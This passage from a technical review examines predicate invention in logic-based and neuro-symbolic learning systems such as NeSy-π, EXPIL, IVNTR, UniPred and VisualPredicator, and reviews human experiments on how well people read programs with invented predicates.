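4. It scores the new predicates in the same way, keeps the best few, adds them to the vocabulary and repeats the process.

Suppose every positive picture shows two objects of the same colour and no negative picture does. The objects are blue in a third of the positive pictures, red in a third and green in a third. The rule "both are blue" then has P = 0.33 and N = 1, for a product of 0.33. Joining it with the rules for red and green raises P to 1 and leaves N at 1, for a product of 1. The joined predicate has the highest product and means "same colour", a concept nobody supplied.

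On four patterns in three-dimensional scenes, αILP alone had accuracies between 0.55 and 0.87, and with NeSy-π it reached 1.00 on all four. Sha and colleagues withheld the hand-written definitions, such as "same colour", that αILP normally gets. The result therefore measures how much invention helps when an expert's definitions are missing, not whether the inventions are as good as the expert's. Joining cases with "or" also works only when there are few cases. In a two-dimensional pattern called "full house", the four objects must all differ from one another, which is possible in 3,024 ways, and accuracy reached only 0.90. The simple solution would be to define "contains a matching pair" and negate it, but NeSy-π has no negation.

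The program for "two pairs" is one of those with perfect accuracy. One of the invented predicates that Sha and colleagues print is the following, with shorter variable names and without the conditions that merely place both objects in the picture:

```
inv_pred2(A,B) :- color(A,blue), shape(A,sphere).
inv_pred2(A,B) :- color(A,green), color(B,green).
inv_pred2(A,B) :- color(A,pink), color(B,pink).
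```

inv_pred2 is true of two green objects, two pink objects, or a blue sphere followed by anything, which matches no everyday concept. Another predicate, inv_pred4, is true of any two objects of the same colour and of a blue cube followed by anything. The full program requires both predicates to hold of the same two objects, which must also have the same shape. Together, these conditions exclude most of the odd cases, leaving "same colour and shape, unless both are blue cubes". The program tests the other two objects with simpler predicates that lack this exception, so it can still recognise a pair of blue cubes there. As printed, the program fails only on four blue cubes, which count as two pairs by the paper's description of the pattern.

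Every line of this program is easy to read, but to understand what it does, a reader has to work out how two strange predicates interact. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this difficulty.

A simpler-looking example has a different problem. In the journal version's pattern "close", the two objects in a positive picture are at most a seventh of the table's width apart, and those in a negative picture are at least half the width apart. In the same shortened notation, where in(A,P) means that picture P contains object A, the learned program begins:

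```
target(P) :- in(A,P), in(B,P), inv_pred253(A,B).
inv_pred253(A,B) :- rho(A,B,rho4).
```

Four more clauses cover rho5 to rho8. The scale rho divides the table's width into 20 equal steps, and Sha and colleagues interpret the predicate as a distance between 15% and 40% of the width. By the paper's numbering, in which rho0 runs from 0% to 5%, it would be 20% to 45%. On either reading, the predicate is false of every pair that is close by the stated definition, since a seventh is about 14%, so anyone who classified the pictures by the printed rule would reject all the positive ones. Yet the measured P was 1.00, so the system accepts them. At least one of the scale, the printed rule and the description of the pattern must be wrong.

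Sha and colleagues also arranged objects into the 26 letters of the alphabet and trained the system to tell each letter from the others. Invention raised the average P × N from 0.855 to 0.911 and cut the average training time from 126 minutes to 65. They then tested the learned rules on near misses, made by removing one object from a correct letter. The average N fell from 0.98 to 0.77, while αILP alone scored 0.70 on the near misses. Sha and colleagues call this result robust, but the average confidence in a wrong picture rose from 0.02 to 0.23. The learned definitions are looser than the patterns that generated the pictures. They might still be close to people's idea of the letters, since many people would accept an A with one object missing.

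### Written definitions for games

*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to games. In one game, Getout, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. A trained agent plays first, and EXPIL collects 800 recorded situations for each action. People supply only distance, direction and a test for whether an object is absent.

EXPIL cuts distance into 100 narrow ranges and direction into 90, which gives more than 800 candidate predicates for the objects in Getout. The necessity of a candidate for jumping is how often it is true when the agent jumps, and its sufficiency is how often it is false when the agent does something else. "The enemy is somewhere on the map" has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, so it is useless by itself. Fewer than 2% of the candidates have a necessity above 0.1 for any action. EXPIL keeps those, uses them to build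 rules, and joins rules that differ only in the range. It then removes ranges one by one until the sufficiency is high enough. The definition of one resulting predicate begins:

```
InvP1(X) :- Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy,player,X).
```

Three more clauses cover the next three ranges, so the predicate is true when the enemy's distance is between 4% and 8% of the maximum. Sha and colleagues interpret it as "a safe jumping distance", although the definition only includes the distance. Their interpretation is plausible because EXPIL chose these ranges based on where the trained agent often jumped, and a good agent probably jumps where it is safe. Confirming it would require testing jumps from other distances.

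The table gives average scores. PPO is a standard method for training neural networks by trial and error, and NUDGE is the rule-based agent that EXPIL extends.

| Game | Random play | Human | PPO | NUDGE | EXPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

NUDGE normally uses predicates written for each game. Without them it did worse than random play in two of the three games, so EXPIL's large lead over it mainly shows how much a rule-based agent depends on its predicates. PPO, a purely neural agent, is the more informative comparison. EXPIL clearly beat PPO in Getout and Threefish. It came slightly behind in Loot, although the paper's introduction lists outperforming purely neural agents as a contribution.

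EXPIL plays Getout with 27 rules, Threefish with 59 and Loot with 101. Each rule has a learned weight, and when several rules apply, the weights determine the move. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a move this way has no logical explanation. A person could therefore understand all 101 rules for Loot and still need to calculate with the weights to predict the agent's next move.

### Inventing predicates while repairing a model

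NeSy-π and EXPIL learn from a fixed set of examples. In Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues' *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (2026), an agent invents predicates while it explores. Before each step, it predicts the next state using its rules about how actions change the world. If a predicted change does not happen, it deletes the rules responsible. If an unpredicted change happens, it builds a new rule much as Metagol does, filling in metarules and inventing a predicate wherever the proof needs one, down to a fixed depth. Before adding an invented predicate, it checks a register for an existing one with the same definition.

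The test was Lava Crossing, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. One invented predicate, p2, appears to mean "moving", and the agent uses it both in the rule for changing position and in the rule for dying. With the metarule P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y), R(Y), for instance, it could define "moving into lava" like this:

```
p5(X,Y) :- p2(X,Y), lava(Y).
```

By step 23 the model had settled at 43 clauses, 28 of which defined invented predicates. The agent reached the goal on its second attempt, whereas PPO first succeeded on attempt 129. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues say that a logic-based learner would be expected to do better on a grid. People had also encoded the game as symbolic facts and assigned types to the supplied predicates, which is a large part of the work when the input is an image. The learned model worked on a larger grid without further training,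 as expected, since its rules refer to relations between squares rather than to particular coordinates.

The paper includes a proof that if the metarules can express a correct set of rules, the final model contains it. The model may also contain wrong rules, because a rule is removed only when it makes a wrong prediction, and there are few chances for that in 23 steps. Suppose the agent has died once, in a lava square beside a wall. A rule that being beside a wall causes death fits that experience as well as a rule that lava does, and it would stay in the model until the agent walked along a wall unharmed.

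The evidence for interpretability is a figure showing a selection of the learned rules. Its caption explains five predicates, p1 to p5, and the explanations are convincing. But the researchers knew the game, chose which rules to show and wrote the labels, so the figure doesn't show how well a newcomer would understand the other invented predicates. The claims that NeSy-π's and EXPIL's rules are interpretable have the same kind of support. None of the three projects reports a blind test, in which readers would see randomly chosen predicates without any suggested meanings and try to say when each one is true.

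### Neural predicates for planning

A robot that has to tidy a table needs predicates to plan several actions ahead. It describes each action with an operator, which lists the conditions the action needs and the facts it makes true or false. Grasping an object, for example, requires an empty hand, and afterwards "holding the object" is true and "the hand is empty" is false. A planner can search through sequences of operators very quickly, but only if the predicates capture the differences that matter.

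In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) generated candidate predicates from a fixed grammar and kept those that made planning efficient. They estimated efficiency with a proxy score that takes less computation, and later robot systems reuse this kind of score. Fixed grammars work poorly on raw images and other complicated inputs, so in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) replaced the grammar-generated candidates with neural networks. Their system, IVNTR, learns from demonstrations that record the state before and after every action, without labels for what each predicate should mean.

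IVNTR proposes how each action changes a predicate, then tests whether a neural network can learn a predicate that fits. Each proposal is a list that assigns every action +1 if it makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. The search is large, with 81 possible lists for four actions and 59,049 for ten. For each list it tries, IVNTR trains a network on the recorded states and uses the remaining error to help choose the next list. It pools the networks with low error and uses a planning score to select the final set.

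One possible guess is that picking up an object makes a predicate false, putting it down makes the predicate true, and pushing a box has no effect. A network can learn such a predicate because "the hand is empty" behaves this way. If the guess were that pushing also makes the predicate false, the network would have to output false for the state just after a push. But whenever the robot then picked something up, the network would also have to output true for that same state, because picking up is supposed to change the predicate from true to false. No network can do both, so the error stays high and IVNTR rejects the guess.

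A low error shows that the predicate changes at the right times, but not what the predicate means. If the gripper always opens wide when it releases an object, "the gripper is wide open" fits the demonstrations as well as "the hand is empty" does. The two predicates have different truth values only when the robot starts a task with its gripper empty and closed. The demonstrations therefore allow a reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches correct answers with wrongly learned concepts.

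One of IVNTR's predicates, P2_1(?r,?t), takes a robot and a target object as arguments. Its list, [+1, +1, 0, 0], gives the effects of four actions. Gazing at the target or grasping it makes the predicate true, and the other two actions do not change it. A reader might guess that it means something like "the robot has found the target", but there is no definition to check the guess against. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* reports that Li and colleagues describe the physical meaning of their predicates as hard to interpret, because the predicates are neural networks.

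The predicates work well as abstractions for planning. Across six simulated robot domains, Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 77% on unseen tasks, while most existing approaches stayed below 35%. A four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm also used the method for two long tasks involving new objects. In one simulated domain, every training task had one platform and the test tasks had two, so the robot had to combine actions in an order it had never seen. This is good evidence that the predicates capture something general about the tasks, although nobody can say exactly what it is.

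### Language models propose, networks learn

IVNTR's search is slow, and a language model can often predict what matters in a task from the names of the actions. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniPred, which uses a language model to propose predicates and their +1, −1 and 0 lists. The predicates are still neural networks. When the input is an image, they use features extracted by a pre-trained vision model; in other tasks they use object positions or three-dimensional scans.

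For each proposal, UniPred trains a network with a two-part error. The first part penalises any change in a predicate that an action should not affect. The second compares the network's outputs with the expected change. If picking up a toy should make "hand empty" false, and the network gives 0.9 before the action and 0.2 after it, the second part is the average of −ln(0.9) and −ln(0.8), or about 0.16. UniPred typically accepts a predicate only when its error is below 0.005, which corresponds to outputs of about 0.995 and 0.005. It sends a score to the language model, which then revises its proposals.

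From the accepted predicates, UniPred adds one at a time to its final set, always choosing the one that most improves a planning score. The score is better when the planner reproduces the demonstrated plans and has to consider fewer states on the way. UniPred can also combine a selected predicate with "not", "some" and "all". Wang and colleagues print this example from a table-cleaning task:

```
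∀?toy. ¬P_toy_table_0(?toy,?table)
```

The formula is a condition for wiping the table, and it holds when P_toy_table_0 is false of every toy. Since a robot should wipe only after removing the toys, P_toy_table_0 presumably means "the toy is on the table". The formula is a written definition whose logic anyone can read, but the predicate inside it is a network whose name records only the types of its arguments. A reader's confidence in the formula therefore depends on a guess about what the predicate means.

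The earlier method, IVNTR, fails on this formula because its selection step needs actions to have fixed effects, and no action has a fixed effect on the formula. Picking up a toy makes it true only if that was the last toy. UniPred instead recalculates such formulas from the simpler predicates after each action. The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks solved and the learning time. The graph network is a neural baseline that imitates the demonstrations directly.

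| Domain | Graph network | IVNTR | UniPred | IVNTR, minutes | UniPred, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 11.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 85 | 20 |
| Blocks | 38.8 | 73.2 | 81.6 | 216 | 68 |
| Tools | 0 | 100 | 100 | 753 | 196 |
| Table cleaning | 0 | 0 | 93.4 | – | 13 |

When Wang and colleagues gave IVNTR the new selection step, its success at table cleaning rose from 0% to 91.6%. Most of the gain on this task therefore comes from handling "all" and "not" properly, and the language model mainly saves time.

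In another experiment, they removed the names of the actions and known predicates from the language model's prompt, leaving little more than the types of the arguments. Across three simulated domains, the success rate on unseen tasks fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took 310 minutes instead of 95. The names helped the language model find useful predicates sooner, but the planner did about as well with predicates found without them, so success at planning is poor evidence that a predicate means what its name suggests.

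Wang and colleagues compared two predicates, "in the box" and "hand empty", with the concepts behind their names. For each predicate, they collected 100 photographs, half positive and half negative, with objects and backgrounds that were not in the training data. The networks performed poorly at first. After the researchers enlarged the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the original pictures, accuracy was 97% for "in the box" and 88% for "hand empty". They present this as a test of robustness, but it also directly measures concept alignment. It is the only interpretability evidence for these systems that measures alignment using human concepts and labelled photographs, and it covers two predicates with obvious names. Predicates such as P_toy_table_0 could be tested in the same way once someone proposed a meaning for them.

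### Code that asks questions about pictures

In Liang, Kumar and colleagues' *VisualPredicator* (2024), an invented predicate is a short program in the language Python. The program can read the robot's sensors, do calculations, and ask a vision-language model about a picture. The predicates that the system learned include one for whether a jug is inside a coffee machine and one for whether a balance beam is level. The paper prints the code for Holding, which judges whether the robot is holding a block. Its last line asks the model to judge a short statement, with the block's label filled in where the braces stand:

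```
"{block.id_name} is held by the robot"
```

Before that, the program checks whether the robot's fingers are open. If they are, the robot can't be holding anything, and the program answers no. Otherwise the program crops the picture to the block and the robot, and the model judges whether the statement in quotation marks is true of the cropped picture. To make the answer more reliable, the system prints a number on each object in the picture and tells the model the previous action and its own previous answer.

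A predicate can also be computed from other predicates without looking at a picture. OnPlate is true of a block that sits on a plate, or on another block that is on the plate, however tall the stack. The printed Python takes about 20 lines, but two clauses say the same:

```
on_plate(X,Y) :- directly_on_plate(X,Y).
on_plate(X,Y) :- directly_on(X,Z), on_plate(Z,Y).
```

The recursion has the same form as in the definition of reachable, and it can also loop. If the vision-language model's output wrongly placed block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 1, and neither was directly on a plate, the printed program would keep calling itself.

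VisualPredicator gets candidate predicates by prompting a vision-language model in three ways. The first is to show the model situations in which a skill succeeded and failed, and ask for code that tells them apart. The second is to show it pictures from before and after an action, and ask for code that describes the change. The third is to ask for logical extensions of existing predicates, which is how predicates like OnPlate tend to arise. Many proposals are useless, so the system scores whole sets of predicates by learning operators from each set and measuring how well they predict which actions succeed, with a preference for smaller sets. It starts from the predicates that define the goal and adds one candidate at a time. Once the robot has found enough successful plans, the system switches to the planning score of Silver and colleagues.

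The robot learns from experience it collects itself, without demonstrations. Liang and colleagues compared the system with six other methods in five simulated domains, and report that it needed less experience, coped better with unfamiliar tasks and was more interpretable. The claim about interpretability is easy to believe if it means that the code is readable, at least for programmers. But reading the code can't show whether Holding is true of the same situations as the concept "holding", because that depends on how the vision-language model answers one question about many pictures.

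Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the accuracy of the judgements matters. They tested Pix2Pred, the method from *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which also has a vision-language model propose predicates and judge them from images. On photographs of a cluttered table, it failed to propose "hand empty" and gave inconsistent judgements, so it could not learn a usable model. When they supplied the correct predicates and left only the judging to the vision-language model, it solved 33% of the unseen table-cleaning tasks. When they also supplied correct judgements for a single relation, whether the robot is near the box, success rose to 73%, compared with 92% for UniPred.

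The word "near" is easy to read, but readers could not have predicted from the word alone that it would cause so much trouble. Part of the difficulty may be that the task needs a particular distance and the word does not specify one. The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues used only five unseen tasks, repeated with different random seeds, and UniPred's networks had trained on 20 demonstrations from the same setting. The vision-language model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the figures are little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would judge the same pictures.

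### Breaking a hard question into simpler ones

Even a strong model may find some questions easier than others. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules*, the May 2026 workshop paper that cites Li and colleagues' remark about interpretation, argues that vision-language models can be unreliable when one question hides a complicated concept, and gives the predicate jug_filled(J) as an example. It proposes to define such concepts by rules over simpler predicates, so that the model judges only the simple ones and logic does the rest. A made-up definition might be:

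```
jug_filled(J) :- upright(J), contains_liquid(J), liquid_near_rim(J).
```

When the system wrongly decides that a jug is not full, a person can see which of the three judgements failed. They can also object to the definition itself, for example because a jug filled to the measuring line should count as full.

The benefit for accuracy is less certain. Suppose the model recognises each of the three conditions 95% of the time when it holds, and the errors are independent. It then recognises all three, and so a full jug, only 86% of the time. Breaking up the question improves accuracy on full jugs only if the model recognises them less often than that when asked directly. The rule could still be better at rejecting jugs that are not full, since one correct "no" is enough.

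*ExoPredicator* (2025), which follows VisualPredicator's general approach, also keeps the basic vocabulary simple. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose a small set of essential predicates and to avoid ones that merely combine others with "and", "or" or "not". The system then uses a planning score to select among the proposals.

The workshop paper, *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, uses Popper to learn how a robot should build towers from blocks of different materials on a three-by-three grid. Popper learns one predicate for which material belongs at which height, another for what counts as a tower, and a third for where towers may stand, reusing earlier definitions in later ones. The definition of a tower is recursive and moves up one level at a time, so it also covers towers taller than any in the training examples. People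 chose the three predicates and supplied examples of each, so the predicates were taught rather than invented, like Magiera and colleagues' arithmetic helpers. The experiment tests only the logical half of the paper's idea. The system received the basic facts ready-made, without a vision model, so the results provide no evidence that simpler questions get more reliable answers.

The researchers had generated the examples from a known set of rules, so they could check whether the learned rules were logically correct as well as whether the robot built the towers. To get both right every time, the system needed 243 examples in total when they were sampled randomly and 77 when they were chosen by hand. With fewer examples, the robot sometimes reached its goal using rules that were only approximately correct.

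## Trials of how well people read programs with invented predicates

The developers of most of these systems judged the readability of their own rules. Measuring readability requires asking people who don't already know what a program does questions with right and wrong answers. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues devised such a test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) and used it in two experiments with students. The first compared programs with and without an invented predicate.

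### A reading test for programs

The test follows school comprehension exercises, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program, for a given group of people, as the mean accuracy with which members of the group can classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. The same program can therefore be comprehensible to logicians but not to doctors.

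A predicate is public for a group if everyone in the group already knows it, as almost everyone knows "mother", and private otherwise. Predicate recognition is the proportion of readers who give a predicate's correct public name when they see its definition under a private name. For example, a reader who sees the two clauses for inv in the grandparent program and writes "parent" has recognised the predicate.

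Muggleton and colleagues also measure a program's textual complexity by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function or variable. The clause grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z) has three predicates and six variables, so its complexity is nine. The researchers expected people to apply a program better if they recognised what it defined, and expected an invented predicate to help most where it shortened the program most.

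### Four family relations

The first experiment used four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each had one version that used only mother and father and another with an invented predicate for "parent". With its variables renamed, this is the anonymous version of ancestor that includes "parent":

```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,B).
p(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- q1(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- q2(A,B).
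```

Here q1 stands for father, q2 for mother, and two-letter codes for the names of people. The version with familiar names uses father and mother in the last two lines, and names such as Bill and Alice for the people. The target was always called p and the invented predicate p1.

Counting symbols as the definition prescribes shows how differently "parent" affects the four programs:

| Relation | Complexity without "parent" | Complexity with "parent" |
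|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The invented predicate makes the great-grandparent program four times shorter, hardly changes ancestor and makes grandfather slightly longer.

Students saw a family tree, the same facts as a list, and the program. They answered seven questions about each relation. Five asked whether the relation held between two people, and students chose "true", "false" or "don't know". For grandparent, one of these was p(bill,bob), which is true because Bill is Ted's father and Ted is Bob's father. The other two asked who could fill a gap, as in p(john,X), where the correct answer was Sam and Jo. The program appeared again beside the first question, which made the task a little easier than the definition of comprehensibility requires.

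The main sample consisted of cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed at least one course in Prolog. Of the 87 who began, three did not finish and the researchers excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, leaving 78.

The design varied whether names were familiar or anonymous, whether the program included the invented predicate, and whether students had to suggest a meaningful name for the predicates before or after the seven questions. For each student, the kind of names and the timing of the naming task stayed the same across all four problems, but the invented predicate appeared in only two.

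### What the invented predicate changed

Adding "parent" raised scores on some problems but not others. The clearest sign of a benefit was on great-grandparent, as Muggleton and colleagues had predicted. Students scored about 1.6 points higher out of 7 on it with the invented predicate, but this difference applies only to those who saw anonymous names and did the naming after the questions. A gap at least this large would also occur about 9% of the time if the predicate made no difference (p = 0.09), which is above the usual 5% limit.

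Muggleton and colleagues describe their hypothesis as partially confirmed, and explain that readers had the most to gain in this combination of conditions because it was the hardest. That is plausible, but they had not predicted which of the four combinations of names and timing would show the effect. If the invented predicate had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would reach a p-value of 0.09 or lower about 31% of the time.

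The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. With 78 students split among eight versions of each problem, each version had about ten readers. On the great-grandparent problem, where the invented predicate saved the most text, the average score across all versions was 6.2 out of 7 (calculated from the published subgroup scores), so few readers had much room to improve.

Participants in the pilot study had even less room to improve. They were 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in Prolog and logic, and 13 of them answered every question on the paper test correctly. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues remark in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, the first report of this experiment, that these students gained nothing from familiar names or invented predicates. With scores that high, the test could hardly have detected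 a gain. The researchers suggest that people new to Prolog might show stronger or different effects.

### Familiar names, and giving a predicate a name

Average scores were higher with mother and father than with q1 and q2 on all four relations. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was 1.55 points (p = 0.03). For great-grandparent it was 1.12 points (p = 0.069).

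For grandfather, the effect of familiar names also depended significantly on whether the program contained the invented predicate. Schmid and colleagues do not state the direction. If the signs of their coefficients follow the same convention as in the great-grandparent result, familiar names helped only readers of the version with "parent". This may be because p1 is easier to decode when its two clauses mention a father and a mother than when they mention q1 and q2.

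The students also tried to name the relations. Two raters judged whether each name for the target was correct. The table gives the number of students in each group and their average score on the seven questions, excluding the four to seven students per relation who gave no name.

| Relation | Correct name: students | Correct name: score | Wrong name: students | Wrong name: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
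| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Students who named the relation correctly scored higher in every case, with p-values below 0.001. Muggleton and colleagues had reason to expect this because, in the pilot study, about a third of the students made notes on their papers, and some had written names beside p and p1, unprompted, before answering. A reader who realises that p means "grandparent" can look at the family tree instead of tracing clauses.

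But the table shows only a correlation. Students who are good at Prolog would probably name more relations and answer more questions correctly, even if naming didn't help them. Working through the questions can also reveal what a relation is, which makes it easier to name. The timing of the naming task is better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers varied it, whereas the table groups students by how well they named the relations. To the researchers' surprise, having to think of a name before the questions did not generally raise scores. This doesn't rule out a benefit from finding the right name, since many of the students who had to suggest one got it wrong.

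The wrong names were often close. For grandparent, students wrote "grandson" or "grandfather", and for ancestor they wrote "related". One described grandparent as "parent of parent with 2 children", which fits the family tree they were looking at but not the rule. Someone who misread a program this way would answer many questions correctly but make mistakes about a different family. The results for grandfather show most clearly that students can misname a relation and still apply it. Only 28 of the 78 students named it correctly, fewer than for any other relation, yet the 46 who named it wrongly still got about five of the seven questions right.

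All these results concern names for the target predicate p. Students who saw the invented predicate p1 also had to name it, but neither report gives the proportion who recognised it as "parent". The experiment also did not compare the name p1 with the name parent, because "familiar names" applied only to mother, father and the people in the tree. It therefore does not show how much a good name for an invented predicate would help readers, which matters now that researchers use language models to supply such names.

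Slower readers tended to be less accurate. The correlation between time and score was −0.38, so time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. Except for ancestor, students who named a relation correctly also tended to be faster than those who named it wrongly, but the difference was significant only under some conditions. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that if a person takes a long time to name a predicate, a learning system could show them pairs of objects for which the predicate is true.

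### Recursion

Ancestor was by far the hardest relation, with an average score of about 4.2 out of 7 across all students, compared with 5.7 to 6.2 for the others. The 39 students who misnamed ancestor averaged 3.08, hardly better than the score of about 3 expected from guessing randomly between the substantive options on questions like those for grandparent.

Ancestor is probably hard because of how much tracing a reader must do to decide, for example, whether Matilda is an ancestor of Sam. The length of the program cannot explain the difficulty, because without the invented predicate, ancestor has less than a third of the textual complexity of great-grandparent.

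1. Sam is not Matilda's child, so the recursive clause requires a child of Matilda who is an ancestor of Sam. Her children are Alice and John.
2. If the reader tries Alice first, the same clause leads to her children, Ted and Megan, and then to Ted's children, Bob and Jane. None of them is Sam.
3. The reader has to go back to John, whose children are Harry and Susan. Harry is Sam's father, so the answer is yes.

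The reader must remember which branches remain untried, and can answer "no" only after trying them all. Someone who has recognised the relation can instead check whether a line runs down the tree from Matilda to Sam. This is consistent with the size of the gap between students who named ancestor correctly and those who did not, which at 2.67 points was the largest of the four.

However, the evidence about recursion is flawed because all the students did the relations in the same order, with ancestor last. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been tired or losing interest by then. The researchers were also astonished that ancestor was the only relation that scored highest in the version with anonymous names and no invented predicate. They planned a follow-up with the order varied to see whether this effect was real, but no such study seems to have appeared.

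### An unfamiliar domain

Everybody knows what a grandparent is, so the first experiment could not show whether a program helps people understand something new. For the second, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. Students read that they worked in a laboratory and had observed two reactions, q1 and q2, that turn one substance into another. They got a list of 21 such observations. They also saw five pairs of substances for which a test had shown an "exothermic" relation and five pairs for which it had not. Metagol had produced four rules, one for each possible sequence of two reactions. One of them was:

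```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).
```

Together, the four rules mean that two substances are related if exactly two reactions, of either kind, lead from the first to the second.

The 43 participants were cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog and logic. One group of 22 first saw only the examples, tried to work out the rule, and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and answering the questions.

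Thirteen of the 22 students attempted a rule, and one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 once they had the rules (p < 0.001). A second group, which went straight to the rules, averaged 4.33, not significantly lower than 5.24 (p = 0.119). Practice with the chemistry problem could explain part of the first group's improvement, but the second group had no such practice.

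The score of 1.76 is lower than random guessing would give, so students probably chose "don't know" often. Some of the later gain may therefore come from students being more willing to answer. But both groups scored well above the guessing level when they had the rules, so they understood at least part of what they read.

The rules helped people more than the examples alone did, so Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of a learner meeting Michie's standard for ultra-strong machine learning. It is good evidence that trained readers can apply a short learned program in an unfamiliar setting. The result doesn't show how well people read invented predicates, because the four rules contain none.

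A version with an invented predicate would have been easy to make. As in the grandparent program, one rule could apply inv twice, with inv(X,Y) true if either reaction turns X into Y. Metagol would find this shorter program first if its metarules allowed the definition of inv. The relation inv has no everyday name, so giving half the students this version would have tested whether people can use an invented concept they don't already have.

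### How far the results extend to learned programs

The researchers constructed the programs in the first experiment from textbook examples about families, although an abstract describes them as learned. The programs have none of the redundant conditions, unused arguments or leftover clauses found in the output of gradient-based learners. The one invented predicate has two short clauses and represents a very familiar concept. Muggleton and colleagues point out that their readers could be expected to know all the family relations.

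Learned programs can be much harder to read than those in the trial. Some of NeSy-π's invented predicates match no everyday concept, and the meaning of pred2 in ∂ILP's harder program for "less than" depends on the picture. If students with Prolog training gain little or nothing from a predicate that means "parent", there is no reason to assume that other people would gain from predicates like these, though the trial doesn't show that these predicates would hinder them either.

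Later experiments with logic programs, such as those in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), have mostly tested whether people learn anything from machine-learned rules. The comparison of programs with and without an invented predicate does not appear to have been repeated with other concepts or readers.

### When should an intermediate concept help?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue that structure ought to make programs easier to understand. Their example is parity, which here means deciding whether an even number of five conditions, x1 to x5, are true. A flat list needs 16 rules, one for each combination with an even number of true conditions. With three invented predicates, eight rules are enough. The first four are:

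```
parity45 :- x4, x5.
parity45 :- not x4, not x5.
parity345 :- x3, not parity45.
parity345 :- not x3, parity45.
```

The predicate parity45 is true if an even number of x4 and x5 are true. The next predicate adds x3 to the count, and two more pairs of rules add x2 and x1. With r conditions, the flat list has 2^(r−1) rules and the structured program has 2(r−1). For ten conditions, the flat list has 512 rules and the structured program has 18.

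Fürnkranz and colleagues expect the structured program to be much easier to understand because it builds up the concept gradually, but they know of no psychological research that supports this. They also think it natural to assume that intermediate concepts help only if each means something to the reader. In their view, the family experiment did not confirm this assumption, because familiar names did not consistently speed up answers and encouraging students to think of names did not help.

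This reading is partly too negative, because familiar names did go with higher average scores, and the published comparisons between the conditions concern scores, not times. It is also too generous, because the experiment did not test Fürnkranz and colleagues' assumption about intermediate concepts. They describe the familiar condition as giving all predicates meaningful names, but p1 was anonymous in both conditions.

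A crowdsourcing study with 390 participants and nearly 3,000 judgments raises a second doubt, about whether shorter rules are better for readers. Participants were shown pairs of rules that were about equally accurate and asked which was more plausible. They did not prefer the shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they preferred the longer ones. Plausibility differs from comprehensibility, since a person can find a rule convincing and still apply it wrongly. Still, the result weakens the assumption that an invented predicate must make a program more acceptable to people by making it shorter.

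### Lay readers and newly defined concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested something close to predicate invention on people without training in logic. They wrote sets of rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In some sets, they defined new concepts on separate lines and then used their names. In others, they wrote out the full condition each time. To give a made-up example, they might define "restless" as "windy or hungry" and use "restless" in two later rules, or write "windy or hungry" in both rules. Each set had one, three or five of these concepts, and readers needed all of them to find the answer.

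The researchers recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments. Many rushed through the questions for the payment, so the analysis includes only participants who passed practice questions. That left 62 and 55 people in the two experiments on new concepts.

Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. In a separate experiment, each extra line of rules added about 1 second. Giving a concept its own name and definition, instead of writing it out in full within the rules, slowed people by about 8 seconds in one subject area and 13 in the other. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports the same surprising result and adds that readers seemed less satisfied with the named concepts. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make a set of rules harder to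 scan.

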